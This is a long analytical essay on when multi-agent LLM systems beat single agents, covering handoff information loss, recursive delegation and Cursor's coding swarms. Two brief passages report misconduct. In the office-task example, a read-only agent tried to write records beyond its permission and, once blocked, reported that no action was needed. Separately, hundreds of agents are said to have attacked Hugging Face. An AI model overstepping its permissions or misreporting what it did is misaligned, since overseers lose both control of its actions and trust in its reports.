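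In *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, a post from the open-source project OpenHands, Neubig makes a related case against fixed roles. He describes a programming system with separate agents to plan, reproduce a bug, locate it, edit the code and verify the result. The verifier can't locate the bug itself, because only the locator has the tools for that. And if the locator passes on only a summary, the later agents may lack details they need. Neubig would instead give one agent a few general tools and all the instructions. He admits that long prompts cost more and can distract a model, but he was writing when GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were recent, and context windows have grown a lot since then.

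Anthropic now gives similar advice to some of its business customers. Its *Building agents* (2026) describes deployments in which companies had often given each team its own subagent, so the system copied the organization chart. A single agent that loaded skills as needed was frequently better, and often cheaper and faster. Cornelißen's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German trade report on the article, adds that one customer measured about twice the speed and that every handoff is a summary that loses some detail. The companies are anonymous, so outsiders can't check the comparisons. Many of these agents also dealt with customers, which is quite different from reading a pile of documents.

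### The case for separate contexts

Yan's argument is strongest against agents that build parts of the same thing. Subagents that only read produce nothing that has to fit together except their reports. Yan accepted this in 2025, noting that Claude Code's subagents usually just answered questions, which kept their investigations out of the main agent's history.

In an example from Anthropic, a group of agents found all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, while a single agent that searched one step at a time did not. The task suits parallel reading well because each board can be researched separately, so the subagents have few decisions to coordinate. Separate contexts also make it less likely that an early mistake will affect the whole investigation.

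The other benefit is a less cluttered main context. Anthropic suggests delegating when a task requires exploring ten or more files or has at least three independent parts. Delegating can help even when everything would fit in one window, since models tend to do worse with longer inputs. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Zhang, 2026) found that a single coding agent made faster early progress when it periodically restarted with an empty conversation. So some of the benefit comes from the fresh context, which a single agent can get without subagents.

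Cognition has partly changed its position. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) still sees little practical use for swarms of agents that write in parallel, but reports success with systems where only one agent writes and the others advise it. In one such system, a second agent reviews Devin's code and finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe.

The review worked best when the two agents shared no context beforehand, which seems to conflict with Yan's earlier advice to share full traces. He gives two reasons for the result. The reviewer has to work out what the code does without seeing the coder's instructions, so it can question a bad instruction that the coder followed. It also has much less text in its context than an agent that has been coding for hours. But a reviewer without the background will raise some objections that don't apply, and the coding agent has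 to filter them out using what it knows about the user's wishes.

Devin can now also act as a manager and delegate to other Devins. Yan reports three problems that took dedicated work to fix and that Cognition is still working on:

- Managers gave instructions that were too detailed, which backfired when they didn't know the code well.
- They wrote to their subagents as if both could see the same material.
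- Subagents didn't, by default, send back messages for the manager to pass on to the others.

The last problem would keep the amendment from reaching the reader of contract 12.

Training may reduce it. In 2025 Yan doubted that agents could settle their differences by talking, and expected the ability to come "for free" as single agents got better at communicating with people. OpenAI has since begun the multi-agent training described above. When hundreds of its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, they formed teams and divided up the work without being told to, according to Understanding AI. Those agents had a common goal and could see why a message would help, whereas the reader of contract 41 can't tell whether anyone needs its one line.

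A reasonable compromise for the buyer is to give subagents the better brief and have them read the folders, while one instance does all the matching, converting and adding up. That instance should also be able to open the original files, because the subagents' reports will leave out some of the choices they made.

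## What is lost when a message replaces the full context

Even an instance that is allowed to open the original files will work mostly from reports. If the reader of contract 12 turns 18 pages into five lines, the orchestrator loses whatever those lines leave out. But 60 short reports are much easier to use than 1,100 pages of contracts. People who build and study these systems disagree about whether this benefit is worth the loss, and the skeptics can cite a short proof from information theory.

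### An ideal reader never gains from a summary

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. Someone who considers two answers equally likely is one bit short of knowing which is right. The mutual information between two things is the amount by which learning one of them reduces uncertainty about the other, on average. For an answer Y and a text C,

I(Y;C) = H(Y) − H(Y|C)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before reading the text, and H(Y|C) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the text fully determines the answer, H(Y|C) is zero and the mutual information equals H(Y). If the text provides no information about the answer, the mutual information is zero.

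Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply this to agents. Let C be everything that a single agent would have in its context, and let M be the messages that agents pass on instead. If the agents compute M from C alone, a standard theorem called the data-processing inequality gives

I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M)

Summarizing, sorting or discussing a text can't add information about the answer that the text didn't contain.

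The same holds for error rates. A reader of C could write the same messages that the subagents would have written, then apply the orchestrator's best possible rule for turning messages into answers. It would be right exactly as often as the orchestrator. The best reader of C therefore makes no more errors than the best reader of M, and may make fewer if the messages omit something useful.

Suppose, for illustration, that amendments have removed the cap from half of all contracts like contract 12. The buyer then starts with one bit of uncertainty about the cap, and a perfect reader of all the files would remove all of it. Suppose also that subagents mention such an amendment only half the time. The orchestrator then hears of an amendment in a quarter of all cases. In the other three quarters, its best guess is that the cap applies, and that guess is wrong one time in three. So it gives the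 wrong answer in 25% of all cases even if it reasons perfectly, and the reports contain about 0.31 bits of information about the cap instead of 1. If subagents always mentioned the amendment, the reports would be as good as the files on this question.

### One agent and several on the same budget

The proof assumes perfect readers, so Tran and Kiela also tested real models. They gave each system the same cap per question on thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model writes while reasoning, before its final answer. Agents in the same system had to divide the cap among themselves. Systems with several agents usually write more thinking tokens, so without this control, an improvement that seems to come from the design may come from the extra computation.

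The questions came from two collections, FRAMES and MuSiQue, and each requires combining several facts. The models were Qwen3-30B, a DeepSeek-R1 model with 70 billion weights, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. In the main multi-agent design, a planner splits the question into ordered steps, a separate agent handles each step and passes its result on, and another agent writes the answer. In another design, agents work on the subtasks in parallel. In the debate design, two agents answer the whole question and criticize each other before a third decides. The table gives average accuracy over all the models and both collections.

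| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Agents in sequence | Parallel subtasks | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

With 100 tokens, no system could reason usefully. From 500 tokens up, the single agent had the best average. Its lead over agents working in sequence settled at about four points, but its lead over debate had almost disappeared by 10,000 tokens. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, debate scored 45.8% and the single agent 42.8%. Two other designs that, like debate, have several agents attempt the whole question did about as well as debate at 10,000 tokens. The two designs that divided the question did worst, as one would expect if handoffs cause the loss.

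With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a cap of 1,000 tokens, the sequential agents wrote about twice as much visible reasoning on MuSiQue as the single agent and still did worse. Both systems failed on the same 714 of the 1,175 questions. Only the single agent was right on 124, and only the sequential agents were right on 72. In 23 of those 124 cases, the correct answer appeared somewhere in the sequential agents' reasoning but not in their final answer.

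These models are now old. But when Tran and Kiela removed the cap and tried several versions of Gemini, stronger models improved both systems, and the agents in sequence did not outperform the other system. The larger limitation is that Tran and Kiela left out tasks that need tools.

### Where the proof stops applying

The proof assumes that the single agent uses everything in its context. The tests of long inputs described earlier showed that real models don't, so a summary can help an agent that would have missed the relevant line in the full text.

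Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the text that Qwen3-30B received. The single agent did better when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the agents in sequence did clearly better at 70%. Both systems got the same damaged text, so the agents in sequence must have made better use of it. Masking 70% of the tokens had a similar effect. However, real documents such as long contracts are not mostly random words. The test closest to a real pile of documents added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, which shrank the single agent's lead but never eliminated it.

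The proof also assumes that the messages are computed only from C. A subagent that searches the web or opens a file may bring in text that the single agent never had. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) describes a proof by Ao and colleagues that makes this condition explicit. They show that a network of agents can't beat one ideal decision maker with the same information unless the agents receive new signals from outside, such as tool results.

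This exception is narrow because a single agent can usually have the same tools. If it runs the same searches, it gets the same results, and the inequality applies again. The subagents' remaining advantage is the one described earlier, that each has a less cluttered context because the search results don't all go into one window.

### When leaving things out helps

*When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that a chain of agents can reproduce a single agent exactly if every agent passes on its entire context. Any difference caused by the handoffs must therefore come from what the messages leave out.

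They treat each message as an information bottleneck, a term for a short description of one thing that should still predict another. Let C now be the sender's context, M its message, X the next agent's own instructions, and Y the correct result of the next subtask. The loss of useful information at the handoff is

Δ = I(C;Y|X) − I(M;Y|X)

and the gain from using a message in place of the full context is

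gain = H(C|M) − β · Δ

H(C|M) measures how much of the earlier material the message discards. The weight β is how much that loss matters to the receiving model, and Yu and colleagues assume it is larger for stronger models. Old search results and abandoned ideas easily confuse a weak model, so discarding them helps it a lot. A strong model can ignore them, so it gains little from their removal, and it could have made good use of a detail that the message dropped.

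Their experiments used three settings with the same limit on the total number of steps:

- an ordinary single agent, with the original task and one growing context
- a single agent that works through a planner's list of subtasks, with everything so far still in its context
- separate agents that work through the same list, each with a fresh context and a short message from earlier work where the task needs one

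Comparing the two settings that use the planner's list isolates the effect of the handoff. The table gives the difference in percentage points, and a positive number means the separate agents did better. The last column instead compares the separate agents with the ordinary single agent.

| Task | What the next agent needs | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-27B, against an ordinary single agent |
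|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated housework) | Where an object is | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 | −6.0 |
| WideSearch (filling a table from the web) | Almost nothing | +7.9 | +6.3 | +2.8 | +2.6 |
| TravelPlanner, commonsense checks | Little beyond its own part | +1.1 | +18.3 | +2.8 | +4.4 |
| WebShop (finding a product) | Prices and product details | +8.0 | +8.6 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | Exact records and dates | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 | −3.4 |
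| TravelPlanner, hard limits such as the budget | The whole itinerary | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 | −17.7 |

Messages helped all three models on the three tasks where the next agent needed little information, though they helped the strongest model least on two of them. They hurt the strongest model on every task where the next agent needed a lot of detail. This fits the account, but the account is flexible, because nobody measured β and Yu and colleagues judged how much each message had to contain from the task's structure. The last column shows that some of the gains came from a weak comparison. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-27B succeeded 99.3% of the time as an ordinary single agent and 91.0% with the planner's list, so the separate agents partly made up for damage the list had done.

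A more direct test deliberately removed necessary information from the messages. When the messages left out the objects' locations and states, success on ALFWorld fell by 1.5 points for the two weaker models and by 5.2 for the strongest. On WebShop, when the messages gave only product names, GPT-4o-mini's score fell by 7.8 points and Qwen3.5-27B's by only 1. So the evidence is decent that stronger models gain less from a cleaner context, but mixed on whether they lose more from omissions.

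In one TravelPlanner task, the traveler wanted three days in Tucson for at most $1,400. The code that split the task didn't put the budget in any subagent's brief, and the separate Qwen3.5-27B agents planned a trip costing $1,599. The same model stayed under the limit when it worked through the list of subtasks with the original request in context. Including the budget in each brief might have prevented this, although agents that book flights and hotels separately would still have to agree on how to divide it.

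In a WorkBench task, an agent had to create an assignment due "next Friday". It was Thursday, November 30, 2023, and the correct date was December 8. One agent could only read records, and another could only write them. With Qwen3.5-27B, the reading agent calculated the date as December 1 and put that in its message. The message had no field for the original phrase or the current date, so the writing agent couldn't notice the mistake. With GPT-4o-mini, the reading agent found the correct date but then tried to create the assignment itself. The software blocked the attempt, and the agent reported that no action was needed.

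### Losses at the sender and at the receiver

In those office tasks, the information disappeared before the second agent read anything. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the answer depends on the sender. In its systems, a small model, the compressor, summarizes a document for a given question. A larger model, the predictor, then answers the question from the summary alone. The compressor acts as a subagent and the predictor as an orchestrator.

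On LongHealth, a set of questions about long patient records, replacing a Qwen-2.5 compressor of 1.5 billion weights with one of 7 billion made the answers 1.6 times as accurate and the summaries 4.6 times shorter. Enlarging the predictor from 70 to 405 billion weights improved accuracy by no more than 12%. Telling compressors to write three, six or nine sentences made little difference to accuracy. The compressor's ability therefore mattered more than the length of its summary. This is a reason for caution about putting cheap subagents under an expensive orchestrator, a common way to save money.

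Summaries from compressors with 7 to 8 billion weights led to answers 4 points more accurate than those of GPT-4o working alone. By the data-processing inequality, an ideal reader of the records would do at least as well as any reader of the summaries, so GPT-4o wasn't using the records fully. On financial filings, compressors of the same size reached 97% of GPT-4o's accuracy.

He and colleagues also estimate mutual information directly, by comparing a summary's probability given its own document with its average probability given documents from the whole set. A vague summary would fit many documents and score low. In one test on web pages, the score correlated strongly with a model's error in predicting text from the summaries (r = −0.84), with higher scores going with lower error. But the score measures information about the document, which may not be information about the answer. A summary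 could identify contract 41 well and still omit the amendment.

About 36% of the compressors' failures were summaries with a wrong answer, 33% were summaries with no answer, and 30% were summaries that left out details the predictor needed. An orchestrator can notice a missing answer and ask again, but it is much less likely to notice a wrong answer or a missing detail. The study mostly used models that don't write out their reasoning first. It also allowed only one message between the two models, so a system that allows follow-up questions might do better.

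A complete and correct message can fail too. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, divide the loss into three parts:

L_total = L_ext + L_abs + L_close

L_ext is useful information that the sender has but doesn't put in the message. L_abs is information in the message that the receiver fails to take in. L_close is information that the receiver has taken in but doesn't turn into the right action. In the contract review, L_close would be the loss if the orchestrator noted that the cap was gone but still entered €2 million in its total.

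Xie and colleagues isolated the receiver's effect by sending identical messages to eight models, which had to choose the next target and action in a coding task from the ContextBench collection. Six of the models got both right between 68% and 73% of the time. GLM-5 chose the right target in 74% of cases but got both right in only 38%. MiniMax-M2.5 chose the right target in 61% and got both right in 4%. In a related test, models like these two often chose to read a file when the scoring expected an edit. Reading a file before editing it is often sensible, so some of these errors may reflect the scoring more than the models.

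The wording of a message can also affect accuracy. When Xie and colleagues rewrote messages in a stricter code without changing their content, accuracy fell by 13.5 points on one collection, 6 on another and 3.5 on a third, and stayed the same on a fourth.

One experiment compared a receiver's results when it got no message, a message of at most 128 tokens, or the sender's full context. The receiver was Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, and the sender was a Qwen model with 80 billion weights.

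| Task | No message | Short message | Full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextBench (choosing the next step in code) | 63.3% | 77.5% | 29.4% |
| ToolSandbox (using tools) | 88.9% | 65.3% | 90.3% |

On ContextBench, the full context more than halved the small model's accuracy, even though it contained everything the sender had. OpenAI's larger gpt-5.4 improved from 60.0% to 77.7% with the full context, and to 85.3% with a short message. On ToolSandbox, the small model already had most of what it needed, and the messages hurt its performance. This effect depended on the pair of models, and messages from a second copy of Qwen3.5-9B raised its score to 91.7%. Xie and colleagues estimate that a stronger sender tends to help a receiver whose accuracy on its own is below about 63%, and to hurt one whose accuracy is higher.

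### Attention tax and handoff tax

A split can therefore be worthwhile even if every handoff loses something, provided that long contexts cost more. Take an invented job of 40 steps that must all succeed, and assume that one step's success doesn't affect the next. A single agent gets less reliable as its context fills up. It completes each of the first ten steps with probability 0.995, each of the next ten with 0.99, then 0.98, and then 0.97. Its chance of finishing the job correctly is

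0.995¹⁰ × 0.99¹⁰ × 0.98¹⁰ × 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

Now give each block of ten steps to a fresh agent. Every step succeeds with probability 0.995, but there are three handoffs, and each preserves what the next agent needs with probability 0.95:

0.995⁴⁰ × 0.95³ ≈ 0.70

The split is ahead by 18 percentage points. It would break even at a handoff reliability of about 0.86, because 0.995⁴⁰ × 0.86³ is also about 0.52.

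The length of the job and the number of handoffs also matter. With only the first 20 steps and one handoff, both designs succeed about 86% of the time. If a fresh agent took over after every step of the full job, with 39 handoffs in total, the success rate would be about 11%.

Anchan and Sen turn this trade into a general model. They call the reliability that an agent loses to a long context the attention tax, and the loss at each handoff the handoff tax. Both are measured as negative logarithms of success probabilities, so that they add up along a chain of steps. If accuracy doesn't depend on the length of the context, there is no attention tax to avoid and the single agent never loses. This is the case that Tran and Kiela's proof describes. If the tax rises in proportion to length, a new agent for every step pays off once the number of steps L satisfies

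L > 2(h + λs) / (λk)

Here h is the handoff tax, λ is the increase in tax per token of context, k is the number of tokens each step adds, and s is the length of the handoff note in tokens. With illustrative values of h = 0.02, λ = 0.000005, k = 400 and s = 300, splitting the task is better when it has at least 22 steps. On a long job, the best number of steps per agent is about √(2h/(λk)), which is between four and five with these values.

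In one experiment, gpt-oss-20b, with little reasoning allowed, had to keep a running balance through ledgers of up to 100 transactions. Some transactions referred to earlier ones by number without repeating the amount. One system used a single agent throughout, while the other started a fresh agent every five transactions with a note from the previous agent.

To measure the handoff tax, Anchan and Sen had agents process twelve transactions and then do the next five twice, once with the full history and once from a note. The note also shortened the context, which matters because the single agent's error rate per transaction rose from 2.7% with less than 2,000 tokens of context to about 71% with more than 36,000. After they corrected for the shorter context, the handoff tax was 0.036, which corresponds to a reliability of about 96.5%. This estimate is very uncertain, and the data are compatible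 with anything from no loss to a reliability of about 84%.

They calculated from these measurements that the split should start to do better at 10 transactions, with a plausible range of 6 to 27. They then compared predicted and observed success. The score leaves out percentage fees, because one mistake in the balance would make every later fee wrong too.

| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Fresh agents, predicted | Fresh agents, observed |
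|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The fresh agents did better than the single agent at every length, and also when only the final balance counted (64% against 49% at 20 transactions). But the shortest ledgers had 20 transactions, so nobody has checked whether the single agent really does better below 10. Anchan and Sen also settled the details of their calculation after the runs had finished, so the close match is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance would be. At 20 transactions, the fresh agents wrote about twice as many tokens as the single agent, most of them in the notes.

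The crossover of 10 comes from one small model on one task. When the same model solved arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of unrelated text, its calculations were about as accurate as without that text, although a quarter of its responses omitted the required answer line. Unrelated text is easy to ignore, but a ledger agent has to keep using what came before. A model that handles long contexts better would reach the crossover later or not at all. The handoff tax also applies to a single agent that clears its context and continues from its own note.

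The ledger notes were reliable partly because Anchan and Sen knew what the notes had to contain. References reached back at most twelve transactions, so agents had instructions to list the last twelve, along with every amount still on hold. The buyer's lawyers have no similar rule for what notes on the contracts must contain.

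## Delegation that repeats

A subagent that gets too much to read can split its part and delegate again. This recursive delegation lets a system take on far more text than any one instance could read. Each extra level also adds a handoff. Iterated amplification, a proposal for supervising AI systems, relies on the same pattern.

### A stack of paused contexts

Programmers know the pattern from the call stack, a computer's list of procedures that are waiting for other procedures to finish. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, apply it to language models:

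1. An instance, the parent, reaches a subproblem and writes a call that contains a question. The software pauses the parent.
2. The software opens a fresh context, the child, which holds only that question, and runs the same model on it.
3. The child works on the question and may make calls of its own. Every context that is waiting for an answer stays paused.
4. When the child writes a return, the software adds the answer to the parent's context, drops the rest of the child's work and resumes the parent.

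A person may still find the child's work in the trace, but the parent can't. In the basic version, the parent also loses the text of its question. If it asked about contract 12, its context now contains "€2 million" but not whether that was a cap per claim or per year. Yang and colleagues therefore describe a variant in which the parent keeps the question too.

Global space is the total length of all the contexts on the stack, and local space is the length of the longest one. Ten nested 5,000-token contexts take up 50,000 tokens of global space but only 5,000 of local space. Only the local space has to fit in the model's context window, because the software can store the paused contexts elsewhere.

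### What a small window can compute

Yang and colleagues prove that this saving can be enormous. Let n be the length of the input and S(n) a context length of at least n. Then

TIME(2^O(S(n))) ⊆ RM(O(S(n)), ∞, ∞)

The left side is the set of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in S(n). The right side is the set that a recursive model can solve with local space proportional to S(n), given no limit on stack depth or total tokens. A model that writes all its reasoning into one context would need exponentially more space for the same problems.

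Each context needs to hold only the input and enough tokens to identify one step of the computation and one position in the computer's memory. Identifying one of a trillion steps takes about 40 binary digits. To find out what was in that position at that step, an instance can ask its children about the step before, and they can ask their own children about the step before that.

The theorem has practical limits. Because S(n) must be at least n, the whole input has to fit in the window, so the result doesn't help with a set of documents that is too long to fit. The stack may have to be exponentially deep, and instances may repeat the same questions unless the software saves the answers. The proof also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

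Depth is essential to the result. Yang and colleagues show that recursion with a fixed number of levels can solve no more than a single instance that periodically summarizes its own context. The exponential part of the theorem therefore does not apply to a system with one orchestrator and one layer of subagents, though such a system may still be useful for other reasons.

They also trained a model with 3 billion weights on logic puzzles, in which it had to decide whether a set of conditions could all be true. It tried a value for one variable, called a child to deal with the rest, and tried the opposite value if that failed. It got 98% of the easy puzzles right, 95% of the medium ones and 64% of the hard ones, where guessing would get 50%. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights and no special training for the puzzles got 88%, 65% and 51%.

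A test on a 4×4 Go board was fairer, because all the models were the same size and learned from the same games. On searches longer than any in training, the recursive model reproduced the whole search correctly 38.5% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a model that kept everything in one context and 5.6% for one that could erase and summarize.

Yang, Li and colleagues (September 2026) asked in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* whether isolated contexts also change what a model learns. Their tasks were nested arithmetic expressions modulo 10, which keeps only the last digit. For example, to compute add(square(double(2)), 1), one context returns 4, the next squares it to get 16 and returns 6, and the top one adds 1 to get 7. They trained two small models on the same computations, one with only the active context at each step and the other with the full trace.

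On new problems like those in training, both were nearly perfect once they had enough examples. They differed on longer ones:

| Length, as a multiple of the training limit of 595 tokens | Active context only | Full trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| More than 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The full trace seems to contain misleading shortcuts. In one of six tests, the right answer during training always equaled a number that appeared elsewhere in the trace. When that stopped being true, the model that saw the full trace still gave that number 92.7% of the time and was right 7.0% of the time. The model with isolated contexts couldn't see the number and was right 87.3% of the time. In all six tests, the model with isolated contexts scored at least 86% and the model with the full trace at most 15%.

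These were six-layer models doing toy arithmetic, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about commercial systems. The theory also covers only subproblems that appeared in training and whose answers depend only on their own text. Contract 12 violates the second condition. The agent reading it will wrongly answer "€2 million" because the isolation that makes a model reliable at arithmetic also keeps it from seeing the other contracts.

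### Storing the text outside the model

A different method deals with inputs that don't fit in any window. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, describe it as follows:

1. The software stores the entire prompt as a variable, a named piece of data, in a running Python session.
2. The top instance, called the root, sees only a description of the variable, such as its length and its first few words.
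3. The root writes code to inspect the text, for example by printing some lines, searching for a word or cutting the text into pieces.
4. The code can also send a piece of the text to another model instance with a question, and save the answer in a new variable.
5. The software shows the root a shortened version of whatever the code prints, and the root writes more code.
6. When the root marks a variable as final, the software returns its contents as the answer.

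An ordinary orchestrator has to write out every brief, but here a few lines of code can send thousands of pieces to other instances. The answer can also be longer than the root's context window, because the code assembles it in a variable.

In one run, GPT-5 had to search 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens to name the winner of a beauty pageant at a town festival named after a fish stew. It guessed likely festival and dish names and searched for them with code. One search turned up a promising article, which GPT-5 sent to a second model. That model found the winner's name, and GPT-5 made two more calls to confirm it. The run cost about 8 cents.

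Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of question. The first is about computer code, and the second has answers spread over 1,000 documents. The third requires sorting a long list of questions into categories and comparing the totals. The fourth requires finding every pair of users who meet some condition. The table gives scores out of 100 and the average cost per question. "Levels" is the maximum number of layers of instances below the root. All rows except Claude Code use GPT-5, and the recursive runs use the cheaper GPT-5-mini below the root.

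| Method | Code | 1,000 documents | Categories | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt in context | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Repeated summarizing | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.1, text in a file | 62.0 ($1.25) | 84.0 ($2.03) | 48.0 ($0.98) | 6.5 ($2.99) |
| OpenCode, text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
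| Text in a variable, no levels | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| One level | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| Two levels | 66.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.55) | 56.5 ($1.10) | 65.5 ($0.33) |
| Three levels | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

On the 1,000 documents, most of the improvement came from keeping the text outside the model, since the score was already 88 without delegation. OpenCode, an ordinary open-source coding agent that had the text in a file, did even better. Delegation mattered more when nearly every line affected the answer, as with the categories and the pairs. Those two tests had only 50 and 20 questions, so small differences mean little. GPT-5's window was only 272,000 tokens, about a quarter the size of the largest current windows, although 1,000 documents wouldn't fit in those either.

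More levels didn't consistently help Qwen3-Coder, a weaker model. Going from one level to three raised its score on the documents from 44.7 to 68.7, but lowered its score on code from 56 to 44 and on categories from 48 to 32. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to mistakes in the code the model wrote. At greater depth, the children also write code and make the same kind of mistake.

Qwen3-Coder also wasted calls, and without a warning in its instructions it could make thousands for a simple task. In one run on the pairs, it stored the correct answer in a variable, recomputed it several times, and then returned a different, wrong answer from its own context. That run cost $1.12. With GPT-5, the typical run cost less than giving the model the whole prompt, but a few very long runs raised the average above that cost.

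### Ten million tokens

Suppose the buyer is now looking at a much larger manufacturer, whose contracts run to 10 million tokens. At the length assumed earlier, that is about 1,400 contracts. The orchestrator starts 200 readers with 50,000 tokens each, or about seven contracts per reader. If each reader writes a 500-token report, the orchestrator has to read 100,000 tokens of reports.

It could also put 15 agents in the middle. Each would read 13 or 14 of the reports and summarize them in 500 tokens, so the root would have only 7,500 tokens to read. But while a reader has about 70 tokens for each contract, a middle agent would have only about five, which is barely enough for an amount of money.

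Say the software deals out the contracts at random. Contracts 12 and 41 will then almost certainly go to different readers, and about 94% of the time those readers will report to different middle agents. The news that the cap is gone could disappear at five points:

- The reader of contract 41 leaves out the amendment.
- The reader of contract 12 reports the cap but not the date of the contract.
- The middle agent above contract 41 drops the amendment, because none of its reports mentions an agreement of 3 March 2021.
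- The middle agent above contract 12 adds the €2 million to a subtotal, and the date disappears.
- The root receives both halves and doesn't connect them.

The middle agents are responsible for two of the five. If every handoff kept its half of the evidence 90% of the time, both halves would reach the root in 81% (0.9²) of cases without middle agents and in 66% (0.9⁴) with them.

The 200 reports fit easily in the root's window of 1 million tokens without middle agents. Filling it would take about 2,000 readers, covering 100 million tokens of contracts. With 200 readers, the middle layer makes sense only if the root would reason much worse with 100,000 tokens than with 7,500. Even then, the middle agents should pass on every unexplained reference to another agreement word for word.

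With the contracts kept in a variable, the root could still search all 10 million tokens for "3 March 2021" and find both documents within seconds. But it would need a reason to search for that date, and the search would miss a contract where the date is written as 03/03/2021.

### Cursor's planners and workers

Cursor has tried repeated delegation on a much larger job. Cursor says its planners can start sub-planners for particular areas, while its workers carry out tasks without coordinating with one another. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that an early version of the system ran for a week with thousands of agents and produced most of a web browser. Fortune (2026) described the project as buggy and incomplete and warned that long jobs with hundreds of agents are expensive.

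Lin describes the next version in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, which appeared on July 20, 2026, according to *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026). Planners split a goal into pieces, workers write the code, and no agent does both. Lin argues that a single agent drifts on long jobs because it has to keep track of the overall goal and the current detail at the same time. He suspects that the swarm works mainly because it keeps each context small, and less because its agents work in parallel.

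Cursor tested the swarm by giving it the 835-page manual of SQLite, a widely used database program, and telling it to write the program from scratch in Rust. The agents had no access to the internet, the original code or the tests. Cursor measured the share of millions of database queries that the resulting program answered correctly. After four hours, the new swarm scored between 73% and 85% depending on the models, and the old swarm between 11% and 77%. Every version of the new swarm eventually reached 100%.

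The costs varied far more than the scores. Lin's text gives only two of the totals below, $1,339 and $10,565. The other four come from The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*:

| Planner | Worker | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| Opus 4.8 only | | $5,153 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |
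| Fable 5 only | | $20,057 |

Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run, so the price of the worker model had the largest effect on total cost. GPT-5.5's workers cost $9,373, while the Composer workers under Opus cost $411. A better planner didn't guarantee a lower total. Fable 5 cost slightly less than Opus as a planner, but its workers used several times as many tokens.

Cursor sells this kind of software, so it has an interest in the result. Composer is its own model, and Lin also calls Grok 4.5 "our" model. According to The Decoder, SpaceX recently bought Cursor's maker. Lin only informally graded the runs that used Opus or Fable alone, so the test shows that the new swarm beats the old one, but not how either compares with a single agent. He also appears to report only one run per combination.

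One of the old swarm's failures was what Lin calls split-brain design, in which two planners build the same thing in different ways because neither knows about the other. With Grok 4.5, the old swarm divided the program into 54 components, including three separate ones for SQL, the database query language. In its first two hours it saved 68,000 changes, about 70 times as many as the new swarm. It had more than 70,000 conflicts between changes, while the new swarm had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. With Fable 5 as the planner, both swarms eventually passed every test, but the old one needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908.

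Cursor first changed the prompts so that planners have to make design decisions themselves and ensure that no two branches below them decide the same question. That doesn't help when planners in different branches disagree, and some kept undoing each other's changes to the same files. Agents therefore record their decisions in shared design documents, and code that depends on a decision links to the document. If two documents contradict each other, another agent merges them, and the links show which code has to change. Cursor also added several kinds of review.

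The buyer's lawyers could use both remedies. The root agent would decide whether a late-payment penalty counts as damages and record the answer where every reader can see it. With a shared list of amendments, the reader of contract 12 could learn of the cancelled cap without relying on the middle agents, though someone would still have to notice that the amendment belongs on the list.

### What happens to instructions on the way down

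Instructions lose detail as they are passed down, just as reports do on the way up. Suppose the lawyers write, "Find out how much the manufacturer could owe in damages, and don't contact any suppliers." The root tells a middle agent to collect the damages caps in one group of contracts. The middle agent tells a reader to extract the amount from each liability clause. Both briefs are sensible, but an amendment that cancels a clause falls outside the reader's brief, even though it matters to the lawyers' question. The briefs also leave out the ban on contacting suppliers, because nobody expected a reader to write to one.

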